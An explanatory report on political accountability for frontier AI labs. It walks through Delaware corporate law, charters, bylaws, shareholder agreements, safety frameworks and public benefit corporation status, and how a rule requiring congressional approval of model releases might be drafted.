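# Political accountability for AI companies: legislative consent, corporate bylaws and control of frontier labs

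## How companies are governed and what political accountability means

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI systems that are among the most capable available. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (part of Google's parent company, Alphabet), Meta, and the AI division of SpaceX, formerly Elon Musk's xAI. Their managers decide which models to train and which to release, and some of those decisions affect people who have no connection with the company. Political accountability means that whoever makes such decisions must explain them to people who answer to voters and can impose penalties or reverse the decisions.

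Many of the checks on a lab's decisions today come from company law, including its founding document, shareholder votes and the board's power to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI has a charity above its board, and Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors. Governments also have powers to stop or change a lab's decisions. A more demanding check would be legislative consent, a rule that a decision may not lawfully go ahead until an elected legislature has approved it.

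### The parts of a corporation

A corporation is created under state law. Its founders file a certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter, with one of the fifty states, and the company can then own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The charter sets out the classes of shares and the votes each class carries. The bylaws, which rank below the charter, contain the rules on meetings, elections, officers and procedure.

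Shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board of a company formed in Delaware manages its business, or directs those who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders therefore do not run the company. A law-school text on Open Casebook makes the same point and adds that every state has an equivalent of § 141. An investor with most of the votes in a lab cannot, merely as a shareholder, order it to cancel a model, but can replace the directors with people who will cancel it.

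Under § 141, holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. But if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can remove them only for cause unless the charter says otherwise. The charter may also give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only those holders can remove those directors without cause. This permission is the legal basis for special shares, which carry votes or vetoes but little or no claim to money.

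Boards act by majority vote of the directors at a meeting, so a minority of the full board can bind the company. On a board of seven, the default quorum is four directors, and if only four attend, three can decide. Unless the charter forbids it, the bylaws may lower the quorum to a third of the board, in which case three directors could meet and two could decide. Without a meeting, a board can act only if every director agrees in writing.

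A board can also delegate nearly all its management powers to a committee of one or more directors. In companies formed since July 1996, such a committee may not change the bylaws or approve any matter, other than the election or removal of directors, that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. Neither limit prevents a board from giving a safety committee the final decision on releasing a model.

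The chief executive's power is also delegated. The bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen and how long they serve, and *The Delaware Way*, a guide on Delaware's corporate law website, counts hiring and firing executives among the board's ordinary decisions.

### Fiduciary duty and the business judgment rule

Directors control a company that other people have paid for, so the law imposes a fiduciary duty on them to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. In an ordinary company, that means the corporation and its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, directors must also weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

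The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own and to keep the company within the law. According to *The Delaware Way*, a director may not have a company break the law to make a profit, and must try in good faith to see that it has policies for complying with applicable regulations. So if a statute forbade releasing certain models without approval, a director who knowingly authorized an unapproved release would breach a duty to the company as well as the statute.

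The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the facts that matter before they decide and to read critically what managers give them. The statute protects directors who rely in good faith on officers or on experts chosen with reasonable care. Delaware courts generally step in only for gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A charter may also free directors from paying damages for breaches of care, but not for breaches of loyalty.

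Courts apply these duties through the business judgment rule. If most of the directors have no conflict of interest in a decision and make it in good faith and with due care, a court will not second-guess it, even if it turns out badly. If most of them have a conflict, the rule may not apply, and the directors may have to prove that the decision was fair to the company.

Conflicts also arise when a company deals with a shareholder who controls it. For most such deals, the current Delaware Code protects the directors and the controller from claims of breach of fiduciary duty on any one of three grounds:

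- a committee of at least two disinterested directors, with the power to reject the deal, approves it on full information;
- the deal, by its terms when it goes to the shareholders, depends on the approval of the disinterested ones, and a majority of the votes they cast, on full information and without coercion, approve it;
- the deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

Suppose a lab's board reads the safety team's test results, hears from an outside expert and approves a release, and the model then causes serious harm. A shareholder who sues the directors over that decision will probably lose, because under the business judgment rule the court will look at how they reached it, not whether it was right. The rule would also protect a board that held back a profitable model out of caution, so it allows directors to be careful but does not require them to be. Someone who is harmed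 by the model but holds no shares generally cannot sue for breach of the directors' duties and would need some other legal claim.

### Why Delaware law matters

A company's internal affairs follow the law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its offices are. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice guide for lawyers, concentrates on Delaware partly because it is a leading state of incorporation, and the frontier labs fit that pattern. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, identifies it as a Delaware company. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) and Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), their quarterly reports to investors, identify them as Delaware companies too. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), recounted in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company completed its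 restructuring in October 2025 after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

SpaceX is the exception. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Texas corporation, so Texas law governs the powers of the board that now oversees the former xAI.

Companies that dislike a state's company law may also be able to reincorporate in another state. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) tracks moves out of Delaware, which drew press attention after a Delaware court struck down Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla in early 2024. The option to move limits how much any one state can demand through company law. Laws that regulate an activity, such as selling a product to Californians, are harder to escape by reincorporating.

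### Accountability, consent and oversight

A decision-maker is accountable to someone who is entitled to an explanation of the decision and can impose a penalty if the explanation is not good enough. A company that publishes a safety report has explained itself, but it is accountable for the report only if a reader can impose a penalty, such as dismissing a director, fining the company or withdrawing its licence.

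The explanation matters as much as the penalty, because people rarely use a power when they cannot tell whether they need it. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *As Anthropic Goes Public* that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose somewhat more. Anthropic and SpaceX both had to describe in their prospectuses who controls the board. But they wrote those descriptions for investors, who may not ask the same questions about a model as citizens would.

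A chief executive is accountable to the board, and directors are accountable to whoever can vote them out. Neither relationship includes the general public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the company's public benefit status allows directors to balance public interests against profit but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders. Anthropic therefore gave a trust the power to elect directors. This makes directors accountable to the trustees as well, but voters do not choose the trustees.

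Accountability is political when the person who can impose the penalty answers to voters. Legislators and elected attorneys general answer to voters directly, while the head of an agency answers to them through the president or governor who made the appointment. Shareholders also vote, but their votes come with their shares, so a person who uses Meta's products every day but owns no shares has no vote. According to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls more than 61% of the company's votes.

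Consent is a different idea from accountability, and a stronger one than consultation or oversight. Suppose a lab wants to release a model and some outside body has a role in the decision:

- **Consent:** the release may not lawfully go ahead until the body approves it.
- **Consultation:** the lab must ask for the body's view, but may go ahead against its advice.
- **Oversight:** the body can inspect and question what the lab is doing, and in stronger versions can step in to stop it.
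- **Later reversal:** the body acts after the release, for instance by ordering the lab to withdraw the model.

If a legislature is too busy or too divided to act, a release is blocked under a consent rule but goes ahead under oversight. Whether it can be reversed later depends on how the model was released. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it has already published for anyone to download.

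Company law already uses several of these tools. Shareholders must consent to some major transactions, and they can penalize directors after the fact by removing them. A person can hold a right of consent without being accountable for how they use it. For example, a shareholder who votes against a merger does not have to give anyone a reason.

### Four test decisions

A constraint on a lab may work on one decision and have no effect on another, so it is useful to test any constraint against four decisions: training a model, releasing it, selling control of the company, and changing the company's mission.

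Training is the computation that produces a new model. Company law treats it as ordinary business, so shareholders have no vote. The board may approve the budget, and managers do the rest. Outsiders may not learn of a training run until it is over, which makes training the hardest of the four for them to influence.

Release means giving people outside the company access to the model, either through the company's service or by publishing the weights. It too is ordinary business, and the decision can be made well below the board. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's chief executive, or a designated alternative, makes the final judgment on whether a model is safe enough to release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit rule referring such decisions to Anthropic's board.

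A sale of control gives someone new the power to choose most of the directors. It can be a merger, a sale of the company's assets, or a private sale of shares that carry enough votes. The board and the shareholders must normally both approve a merger, but that is a weak check when one person dominates both companies. SpaceX accounted for its February 2026 acquisition of xAI as a deal between entities under common control.

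A company's mission has the most legal force when it is in the charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The board and the shareholders must normally both approve a change to a charter. But a mission can also change in practice, without any change in wording, if directors come to interpret it differently. A court would usually be slow to overrule their interpretation.

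By default, shareholders have the right to consent to charter changes and most mergers. Company law gives nobody outside management a comparable right over the training or release of AI models, the decisions that most directly affect people who own no part of the company.

### Five companies in December 2026

Most of the entries below come from the companies' own documents, including OpenAI's *Our structure*, Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The figure for Alphabet's founders comes from a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) covers the listing status of Anthropic and SpaceX, and Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026) covers that of OpenAI.

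| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Listed shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time | No |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect the other three, with 50.1% of the votes in the hands of the founders' company | Yes, since November 2026 |
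| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary business corporation | Alphabet's Class A and Class B shareholders; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control about 52% of the votes | Yes (Alphabet) |
| Meta | Ordinary business corporation | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg controls more than 61% of the votes | Yes |
| SpaceX's AI division | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary business corporation | Class B shareholders elect a majority and all voting shareholders elect the rest; Elon Musk controls both votes | Yes (SpaceX), since June 2026 |

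## Charters, bylaws, contracts and company policies

A lab that wants to limit its own future decisions can write the limit into its charter, its bylaws, a contract with its shareholders or a board policy, all of which rank below state law. The choice matters because it determines who can later change or remove the limit.

For a Delaware company, the ranking from top to bottom is as follows.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | By what vote |
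| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware's corporation statute | The state legislature | Two-thirds of the members of each house, and normally the governor's signature |
| Charter | The board and the shareholders together | A board resolution, then a majority of all outstanding voting shares |
| Bylaws | The shareholders, and also the board if the charter allows it | Normally a majority of the shares at the meeting, or of the directors present |
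| Contract with shareholders | The company and the shareholders who signed it | Normally the agreement of both sides |
| Board policy | The board, or managers to whom it has delegated the matter | A majority of the directors present |

Bylaws must be consistent with the charter, and the charter must be consistent with the statute. The place of contracts in this ranking is less clear. Under § 122(18) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's contract with its shareholders is unenforceable where it conflicts with the charter or state law, but the section contains nothing about bylaws. A company also usually cannot escape a contract by changing its internal rules.

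### What a charter can do

The charter is the strongest place for a limit because it can override the board's general power to manage the company. Section 102(b)(1) of the Delaware Code allows a charter to limit the powers of the company, its directors or its shareholders in any way that is not contrary to state law. OpenAI's charter, for instance, requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

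Under § 102(d), a charter clause can also depend on events outside the company, including a decision or action by any person or body, as long as the charter states clearly and explicitly how the event affects the clause. A charter could therefore bar the company from releasing a model until a named auditor certifies it.

Under Section 242 of the Delaware Code, the board starts a charter amendment by passing a resolution that proposes the change and declares it advisable. The shareholders then vote. The amendment needs a majority of the outstanding voting shares, so an unvoted share counts against it. If a company has 100 million voting shares and holders of 70 million take part, more than 50 million must vote in favor, which is over 71% of the votes cast. Shareholders cannot start this process themselves, so they can add a limit to the charter only if the board proposes it. The board needs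 their approval to remove one.

No charter clause is permanent, because § 242 allows a company to amend its charter in any lawful respect. But drafters can make a clause hard to remove. They can require a higher vote to change it, such as two-thirds of the shares, and repealing that requirement then takes the same higher vote. They can also attach the clause to a special share, because the holders of a class of shares vote separately on any amendment that would adversely change the class's special rights.

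Anthropic's charter combined these methods in the months before its public listing. The company could convert the Long-Term Benefit Trust's single special share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

### What a bylaw can do

Once a company has sold shares, § 109 gives its shareholders the power to change the bylaws. The charter may also give this power to the directors but cannot take it away from the shareholders. Shareholders who want to restrain a lab's managers might try a bylaw first, because they can pass one without the board's agreement. But a bylaw must be consistent with the law, including the rule that directors manage the company.

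The leading case on this conflict is the Delaware Supreme Court's *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008). The pension plan of AFSCME, a public employees' union, owned shares in CA, a software company. It proposed a bylaw that would have made CA repay the reasonable costs of shareholders who ran candidates for the board, if those shareholders contested fewer than half the seats and won at least one. CA wanted to leave the proposal off the ballot. Lawyers for the two sides gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opposite opinions on Delaware law, so the SEC asked the court whether shareholders could pass such a bylaw without the board's agreement and whether this one would cause CA to violate Delaware law.

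The court answered yes to both questions. On the first, it held that the proper function of a bylaw is to define how directors make decisions, not to dictate what they decide on a particular matter of business. The judges treated the proposal as a rule about the process for electing directors, even though it would cost the company money. They declined to draw a general line between process and substance, but they gave examples of permitted bylaws, including one from an earlier case that required every director to attend and approve any board action.

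The proposal failed on the second question because it left directors no way to refuse payment when their fiduciary duty required them to. The court imagined a competitor that gets a few candidates elected to obtain confidential information. Under the bylaw, CA's directors would have had to pay the competitor's campaign costs. The court had already struck down contracts in which boards bound themselves in this way, and it saw no legal difference when shareholders imposed the restriction. The proposal's supporters could still seek a charter amendment or ask the legislature to change the law. The legislature later added § 113, which allows bylaws on reimbursing these expenses.

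The decision implies that a lab's shareholders could probably pass a bylaw requiring the full board to read a safety report and vote before each major release. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code also allows bylaws to require the votes of more than a simple majority of directors. If the bylaw required a unanimous vote, any one director could block a release. A bylaw that prohibited a release outright would probably be invalid, because shareholders would be making the business decision themselves and preventing the directors from responding if circumstances changed.

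### Contracts with shareholders and the Moelis case

Founders and large investors often prefer a contract to a charter clause because a board can sign a contract without a shareholder vote. Moelis & Company, an investment bank, signed such a contract with its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis, in 2014, the day before its shares began trading. According to the case brief *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, there were eighteen categories of action that the board could not take without Ken Moelis's prior written consent. The agreement also let him select a majority of the directors and decide who sat on the board's committees.

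A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued in 2023. The next year the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes, struck down the consent rights, the control over committees and some of the terms on board membership. According to Justia's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, the court found that these terms in effect transferred management of the company to Moelis, in breach of § 141(a). The court upheld some weaker promises by the bank, to nominate Moelis's candidates and to make reasonable efforts to get them elected.

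The decision alarmed companies because such contracts were common. The court knew this, but according to Cadwalader's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, it held that "[w]hen market practice meets a statute, the statute prevails."

The legislature responded by changing the statute. LegiScan's *DE SB313* (2024) records that the governor signed the bill on July 17, 2024, and it took effect on August 1. Under the new § 122(18), a company may promise current or prospective shareholders by contract that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies." The board decides what the company must receive in return, which can be a shareholder's promise to do something or refrain from it.

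Such a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it conflicts with the charter or contains terms that would be unlawful even in a charter. The Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) pointed out that the usual charter clause giving the board general authority to manage the company does not create a conflict. A lab that wants to keep its founder or an investor from acquiring private vetoes by contract therefore needs a charter clause that expressly restricts them.

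The new section did not affect the pending appeal in the original dispute, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) notes. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Chancery decision. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the result depended on whether the agreement was void or voidable. A void act has no legal effect and cannot be ratified later. A voidable act is one that the company had the power to take but did not properly authorize, and a court may refuse to hear a challenge that comes too late. The agreement was only voidable because the bank could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter. The fund lost because it sued nine years after the bank disclosed the agreement and had no good explanation for the delay.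 The court did not decide whether the terms were valid under the old law.

Courts are still working out which contracts the new section covers. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery applied it to the employment agreement of Masimo's founder and former chief executive, who was claiming severance and a large payment in shares. According to *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement* (2026), the court treated this nominal employment agreement as a stockholder agreement. An executive's employment contract at an AI lab could likewise include terms that affect control of the lab.

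### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which tests and safeguards must come before training or release. It is a board policy, the lowest level in the ranking above. Unless a lab has written the same terms into its charter or a contract, the people who adopted the framework can rewrite it. Some laws, such as California's SB 53, penalize companies that breach their published frameworks but still allow them to publish different ones.

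Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. In the new version (2026), the company describes the policy as voluntary and as a "living document." Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to safeguards that would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 separated the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry, and the company wrote that it could not commit to following the second set unilaterally. Anthropic also introduced a public list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments.

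Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new version from inside the company, thought the specific commitments had been a mistake.

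Both sides have a point, but the argument about competition would apply to almost any promise a lab makes on its own. If that argument justifies dropping a commitment whenever rivals do not share it, outsiders should expect labs to drop such commitments when keeping them becomes a competitive disadvantage.

Few people had to agree to the change. Under version 2.2, then in force, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose consent was not required. Shareholders had no vote, and no regulator or legislature had to approve the change.

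Anthropic later gave the trust a larger role. Its log of changes shows that from April 29, 2026 the trust could request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and had to approve the company's choice of reviewers. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the board and the trust must both sign off if Anthropic decides to go ahead partly on the ground that its model adds little to existing risk. These powers come from the policy itself, so a later version could remove them. But the trust can elect most of the directors, which gives the board a reason not to remove them against the trust's wishes.

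Anthropic also revises the policy often. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, was the ninth revision since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026. Most were minor, and one clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it.

### A rule that waits for a legislature

A Delaware lab might want to adopt a stronger rule, under which it would not release any model that scores above a stated level on a named test of dangerous capabilities until Congress approved the release.

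The drafters would have to define "release" and "approval" wherever they put the rule. "Release" should cover licensing the model to another company, or managers could evade the rule through an affiliate. "Approval" could mean an act of Congress, a resolution of both houses or the vote of a named committee, and some of these are much harder to obtain than others. Congress has no standard procedure for answering a private company's question, and no duty to answer it.

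The rule would be valid as a board policy, because directors are free to decide that the company should wait. It would bind the managers, and the board could dismiss a chief executive who ignored it. But a majority of the directors at a meeting could repeal it, even the day before a release. An outsider generally could not sue just because the lab had departed from the policy. If Congress never answered, the model would stay unreleased until the directors repealed the policy.

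If the rule were a bylaw, a court would probably hold it invalid as written under the AFSCME decision, because it would stop the directors from releasing a model even when their fiduciary duty required them to, for example if the company was about to fail and the model was safe. The drafters could add an exception for those cases, but then the directors would decide when it applied, and Congress would no longer have a veto.

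A procedural bylaw would be safer. It could require the board, before any release, to send its test results to Congress, wait 90 days and then approve the release unanimously. Any shareholder could ask a court to enforce those steps. The shareholders could repeal the bylaw, and so could the directors if the charter gave them that power. If Congress did not respond within the 90 days, the board could still approve the release, so the bylaw would require consultation with Congress but not its consent.

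The charter is the most promising place for the full rule. Section 102(b)(1) allows a charter to limit the directors' powers, and § 102(d) allows a clause to depend on the action of an outside body. Neither section's wording excludes a legislature, although a court might still find a conflict with other state law. The clause would have to be precise enough to satisfy § 102(d), so a vague phrase such as "highly capable models" would be risky.

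The board and a majority of the outstanding shares could repeal this clause, which is a serious weakness at a company that one person controls. At Meta, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes and could approve the repeal alone once the board had proposed it. With a two-thirds requirement, he would need the support of other shareholders. The drafters should require the same vote for a merger or a move to another state, since either could replace the charter.

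If the clause is written as a limit on the company's powers, § 124 lets a shareholder ask a court to stop an unauthorized act and lets the state attorney general sue to stop unauthorized business. The company can also seek damages from the directors responsible. The section does not give Congress or members of the public a right to sue. An act is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it, so it would matter how quickly a plaintiff sued. Customers' contracts would stand, and a court order could not recall published weights.

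If Congress never answered, the charter would continue to forbid the release until the board and the shareholders amended it. The drafters could set a deadline, such as six months, but they would have to decide whether silence counts as approval or refusal. If it counts as approval, the lab could release a model because Congress was too busy to consider it. If it counts as refusal, Congress could block the model without debating it, and the pressure on shareholders to repeal the clause would grow as competitors released their models.

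The lab could instead make the promise in a contract with a shareholder, such as a charitable foundation. Section 122(18) allows a company to require the consent of outside "persons or bodies." Its examples are all directors, shareholders or beneficial owners, but the list is not exhaustive, so Congress seems to qualify. The section covers only contracts with current or prospective shareholders, so a promise made directly to the government would have to rest on the company's ordinary power to make contracts, without the new section's protection from § 141(a).

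The foundation and the lab could agree to end such a contract at any time, and a foundation whose wealth depends on the lab's share price might be tempted to do so. The foundation could sue to enforce the promise, but it would struggle to prove a financial loss from a release, so the contract should entitle it to a court order as well as damages. If Congress stayed silent, the lab would have to keep waiting, persuade the foundation to waive the promise, or break the contract. The board and shareholders might also be able to override the contract by amending the charter, which ranks above it.

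The most durable arrangement would combine a charter clause with a special share. The company would issue the share to a body independent of its investors, and the share would carry the right to insist on congressional approval. Repealing that requirement would then need the holder's vote. If the holder were a public agency, the government would have something close to a veto over changes to the rule, though the law governing the agency would determine whether it may hold such a share.

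There is no well-known case of a frontier lab adopting such a clause, or of anyone offering one to a lab. Some documents that might contain one are private. In October 2026, before Anthropic's listing, loops noted that the agreement governing the company's trust and the voting agreement the trust had apparently signed were unpublished.

The proposals closest to requiring legislative consent for a model's release have different aims. LawAI, a research institute, proposed that Congress require the executive branch to get congressional approval before deploying its own AI systems. That requirement would not cover private releases. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic favors having third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, possibly through national regulation. It also makes some commitments that apply only when it is confident that competitors are doing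 the same. It does not commit in the policy to withholding a model until a legislature approves.

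## Public benefit corporation status

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a for-profit form called the public benefit corporation (PBC). According to Dammann's *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024), Maryland passed the first statute for this form in 2010, and Delaware's took effect in August 2013. By the end of 2023, forty-two states and the District of Columbia had some version of it, which many of them call a "benefit corporation."

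Supporters hope public benefit corporation status will protect a company's mission from investors who care only about profit. Whether it does depends on what directors have to do, who can make them do it, and how easily the company can give up the status.

### What the Delaware statute requires

A PBC follows the same law as any other Delaware corporation except where sections 361 to 368 of the code differ. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the charter to state in its heading that the company is a PBC and to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The definition expressly includes scientific and technological effects, so the safe development of AI qualifies easily.

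Section 365(a) then requires the board to manage the company in a way that balances three things:

- the financial interests of the shareholders;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit in the charter.

The section does not rank or weight the three, so a board has arguably balanced them whether it gives safety a little weight or a great deal. The stated benefit may also give little guidance. If a lab's charter commits it to AI that benefits humanity, its directors can argue that an early release spreads the benefits or that a delay avoids harm.

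Under Section 365(b), directors who make these judgments satisfy their fiduciary duties if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and do not make a decision that every sensible person would reject. Dammann considers this protection very similar to the business judgment rule, except that a generously worded test of reasonableness replaces the requirement of good faith. Owning the company's shares is not by itself a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict but fails to balance the three interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so the usual charter clause that frees directors from paying damages covers the failure.

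At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must contain the objectives the board has set, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it to. Shareholders can amend bylaws, so a lab's shareholders could impose a public annual report with outside certification even if the directors opposed it.

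Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if they hold enough shares. Under § 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. OpenAI is unlisted, so its shareholders need the full 2%. Its valuation was approaching $1 trillion in the spring of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, and at that value 2% would be worth about $20 billion. Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, as CBS News reported, so a group of its shareholders with $2 million of stock can bring the claim.

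The public cannot sue to enforce the stated purpose of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Section 365(b) provides that directors owe no duty under the public benefit provisions to the people who benefit from that purpose or whom the company's conduct affects. Dammann gives the example of a PBC that promises in its charter to support economic development in a particular city. If the company ignores the promise, the city cannot sue to enforce it.

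### How a company leaves the status

Delaware originally required holders of 90% of a corporation's outstanding shares to approve its conversion to a PBC. The legislature cut that threshold to two-thirds in 2015. Giving up PBC status also required two-thirds approval.

Delaware's governor signed further amendments on July 16, 2020, according to Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020). They reduced the shareholder vote required to become a PBC, or to stop being one, from two-thirds to a simple majority, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*. They also abolished appraisal rights for these conversions, which had allowed a shareholder who opposed the change to ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares and make the company pay it. The law firm WSGR treats the amendments as part of a trend toward lower barriers to becoming a PBC, but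 they also lowered the barriers to leaving.

A Delaware public benefit corporation can now become an ordinary company through a normal charter amendment. The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what value the statute provides when shareholders can abandon the form so easily, and whether a listed company can keep its benefits.

### What a PBC may do that an ordinary company may not

The best-known Delaware case on companies that put other goals ahead of profit is *eBay v. Newmark*, which the Court of Chancery decided in 2010. It concerned craigslist, a classified ads website that was free for most users. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned most of the shares and did not want to earn more from the site. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and later began to compete with it.

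In January 2008 the two men, as directors, responded by staggering directors' terms, so that eBay could no longer elect one by itself. They also issued new shares in a way that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, and adopted a rights plan, which deters anyone from building up a large stake and in practice kept eBay from selling its shares as a single block. According to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), the court let the staggered terms stand but rescinded the share issue and the rights plan.

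Newmark and Buckmaster had defended the rights plan as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. The Delaware judge found as a matter of fact that they had acted to punish eBay for competing. He also rejected their defense as a matter of law, because directors may promote other people's interests only if this eventually leads to value for shareholders. He held that this rule bound Newmark and Buckmaster because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money.

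The decision is narrower than it may sound because the court examined the rights plan under a stricter standard than the business judgment rule. It did so because directors who defend their control may be serving themselves. The judge wrote that for everyday decisions under the business judgment rule, the court would not question rational judgments about how higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture ultimately help shareholders.

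Suppose a lab has a profitable model ready and the board must decide whether to delay its release for more safety tests. The table compares an ordinary Delaware company with a public benefit corporation (PBC), assuming the directors have no conflict of interest and no other law forbids the release.

| What the board does | Ordinary company | PBC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delays, because it believes that a safer launch will be worth more in the long run | The business judgment rule protects the directors | Section 365(b) protects the directors |
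| Delays, and admits that shareholders will never recover the cost | Shareholders could challenge the decision, citing *eBay* | Section 365(b) protects the directors, unless no sensible person would approve the delay |
| Releases, after informing itself and weighing the risks to the public | The business judgment rule protects the directors | Section 365(b) protects the directors, unless no sensible person would approve the release |
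| Releases, after studying the profits but ignoring the risks to the public | Probably lawful, if the directors understood the risks to the company | A breach of the duty to balance, but only shareholders above the threshold can sue |

PBC status makes the clearest difference in the second row. A PBC's directors can say openly that they are permanently giving up profit, whereas directors of an ordinary company would have to connect the delay to the company's long-term value. This is usually easy for an AI lab, since a harmful release could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Dammann notes that scholars disagree about how far Delaware law puts shareholders first, but that even those who think it does acknowledge that boards have wide latitude to protect other people.

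The extra permission may matter more in a sale of control. Directors who decide to sell an ordinary Delaware company for cash must normally seek the best price for its shareholders. A PBC's directors have a much stronger argument for accepting a lower bid from a buyer with better safety practices.

The additional obligation in the last row is modest, because directors must consider the public but can still release the model. OpenAI's charter goes further than the statute by requiring directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions.

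### Does the status protect a mission?

*Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026), an essay on the history of the form, describes the usual story about it. The law once compelled managers to put shareholder value first, and now it will "not merely allow but require" managers of a benefit corporation to pursue something else as well. To conclude from this that the status protects a lab's mission, one needs three premises:

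1. The directors must weigh the public benefit when they make decisions.
2. Someone can make them weigh it if they do not.
3. The company will still be a PBC when the benefit and profit conflict.

The statute supports the first premise, as long as "weigh" does not mean "put first." The duty may also influence directors without any threat of a lawsuit. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards that take the duty seriously will consider all the good and bad effects of a decision, not only its effect on profit. A safety-minded director can point to § 365 when colleagues object that risks to the public are not the board's concern. But this helps most where directors already want to take the duty seriously.

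The second premise is much weaker. The people most likely to object to a dangerous release cannot sue under the statute unless they own enough shares, and shareholders who own enough often have a financial reason to want the release. If they sue anyway, the directors can answer that they read the test results, considered the risks and reached a judgment that some sensible person would approve. Dammann adds that a failure to protect the public benefit often causes shareholders no financial loss, so directors may owe no damages. Plaintiffs could still ask for a court order, but they would need to learn of the decision in time, and they cannot rely on a report issued every two years for that.

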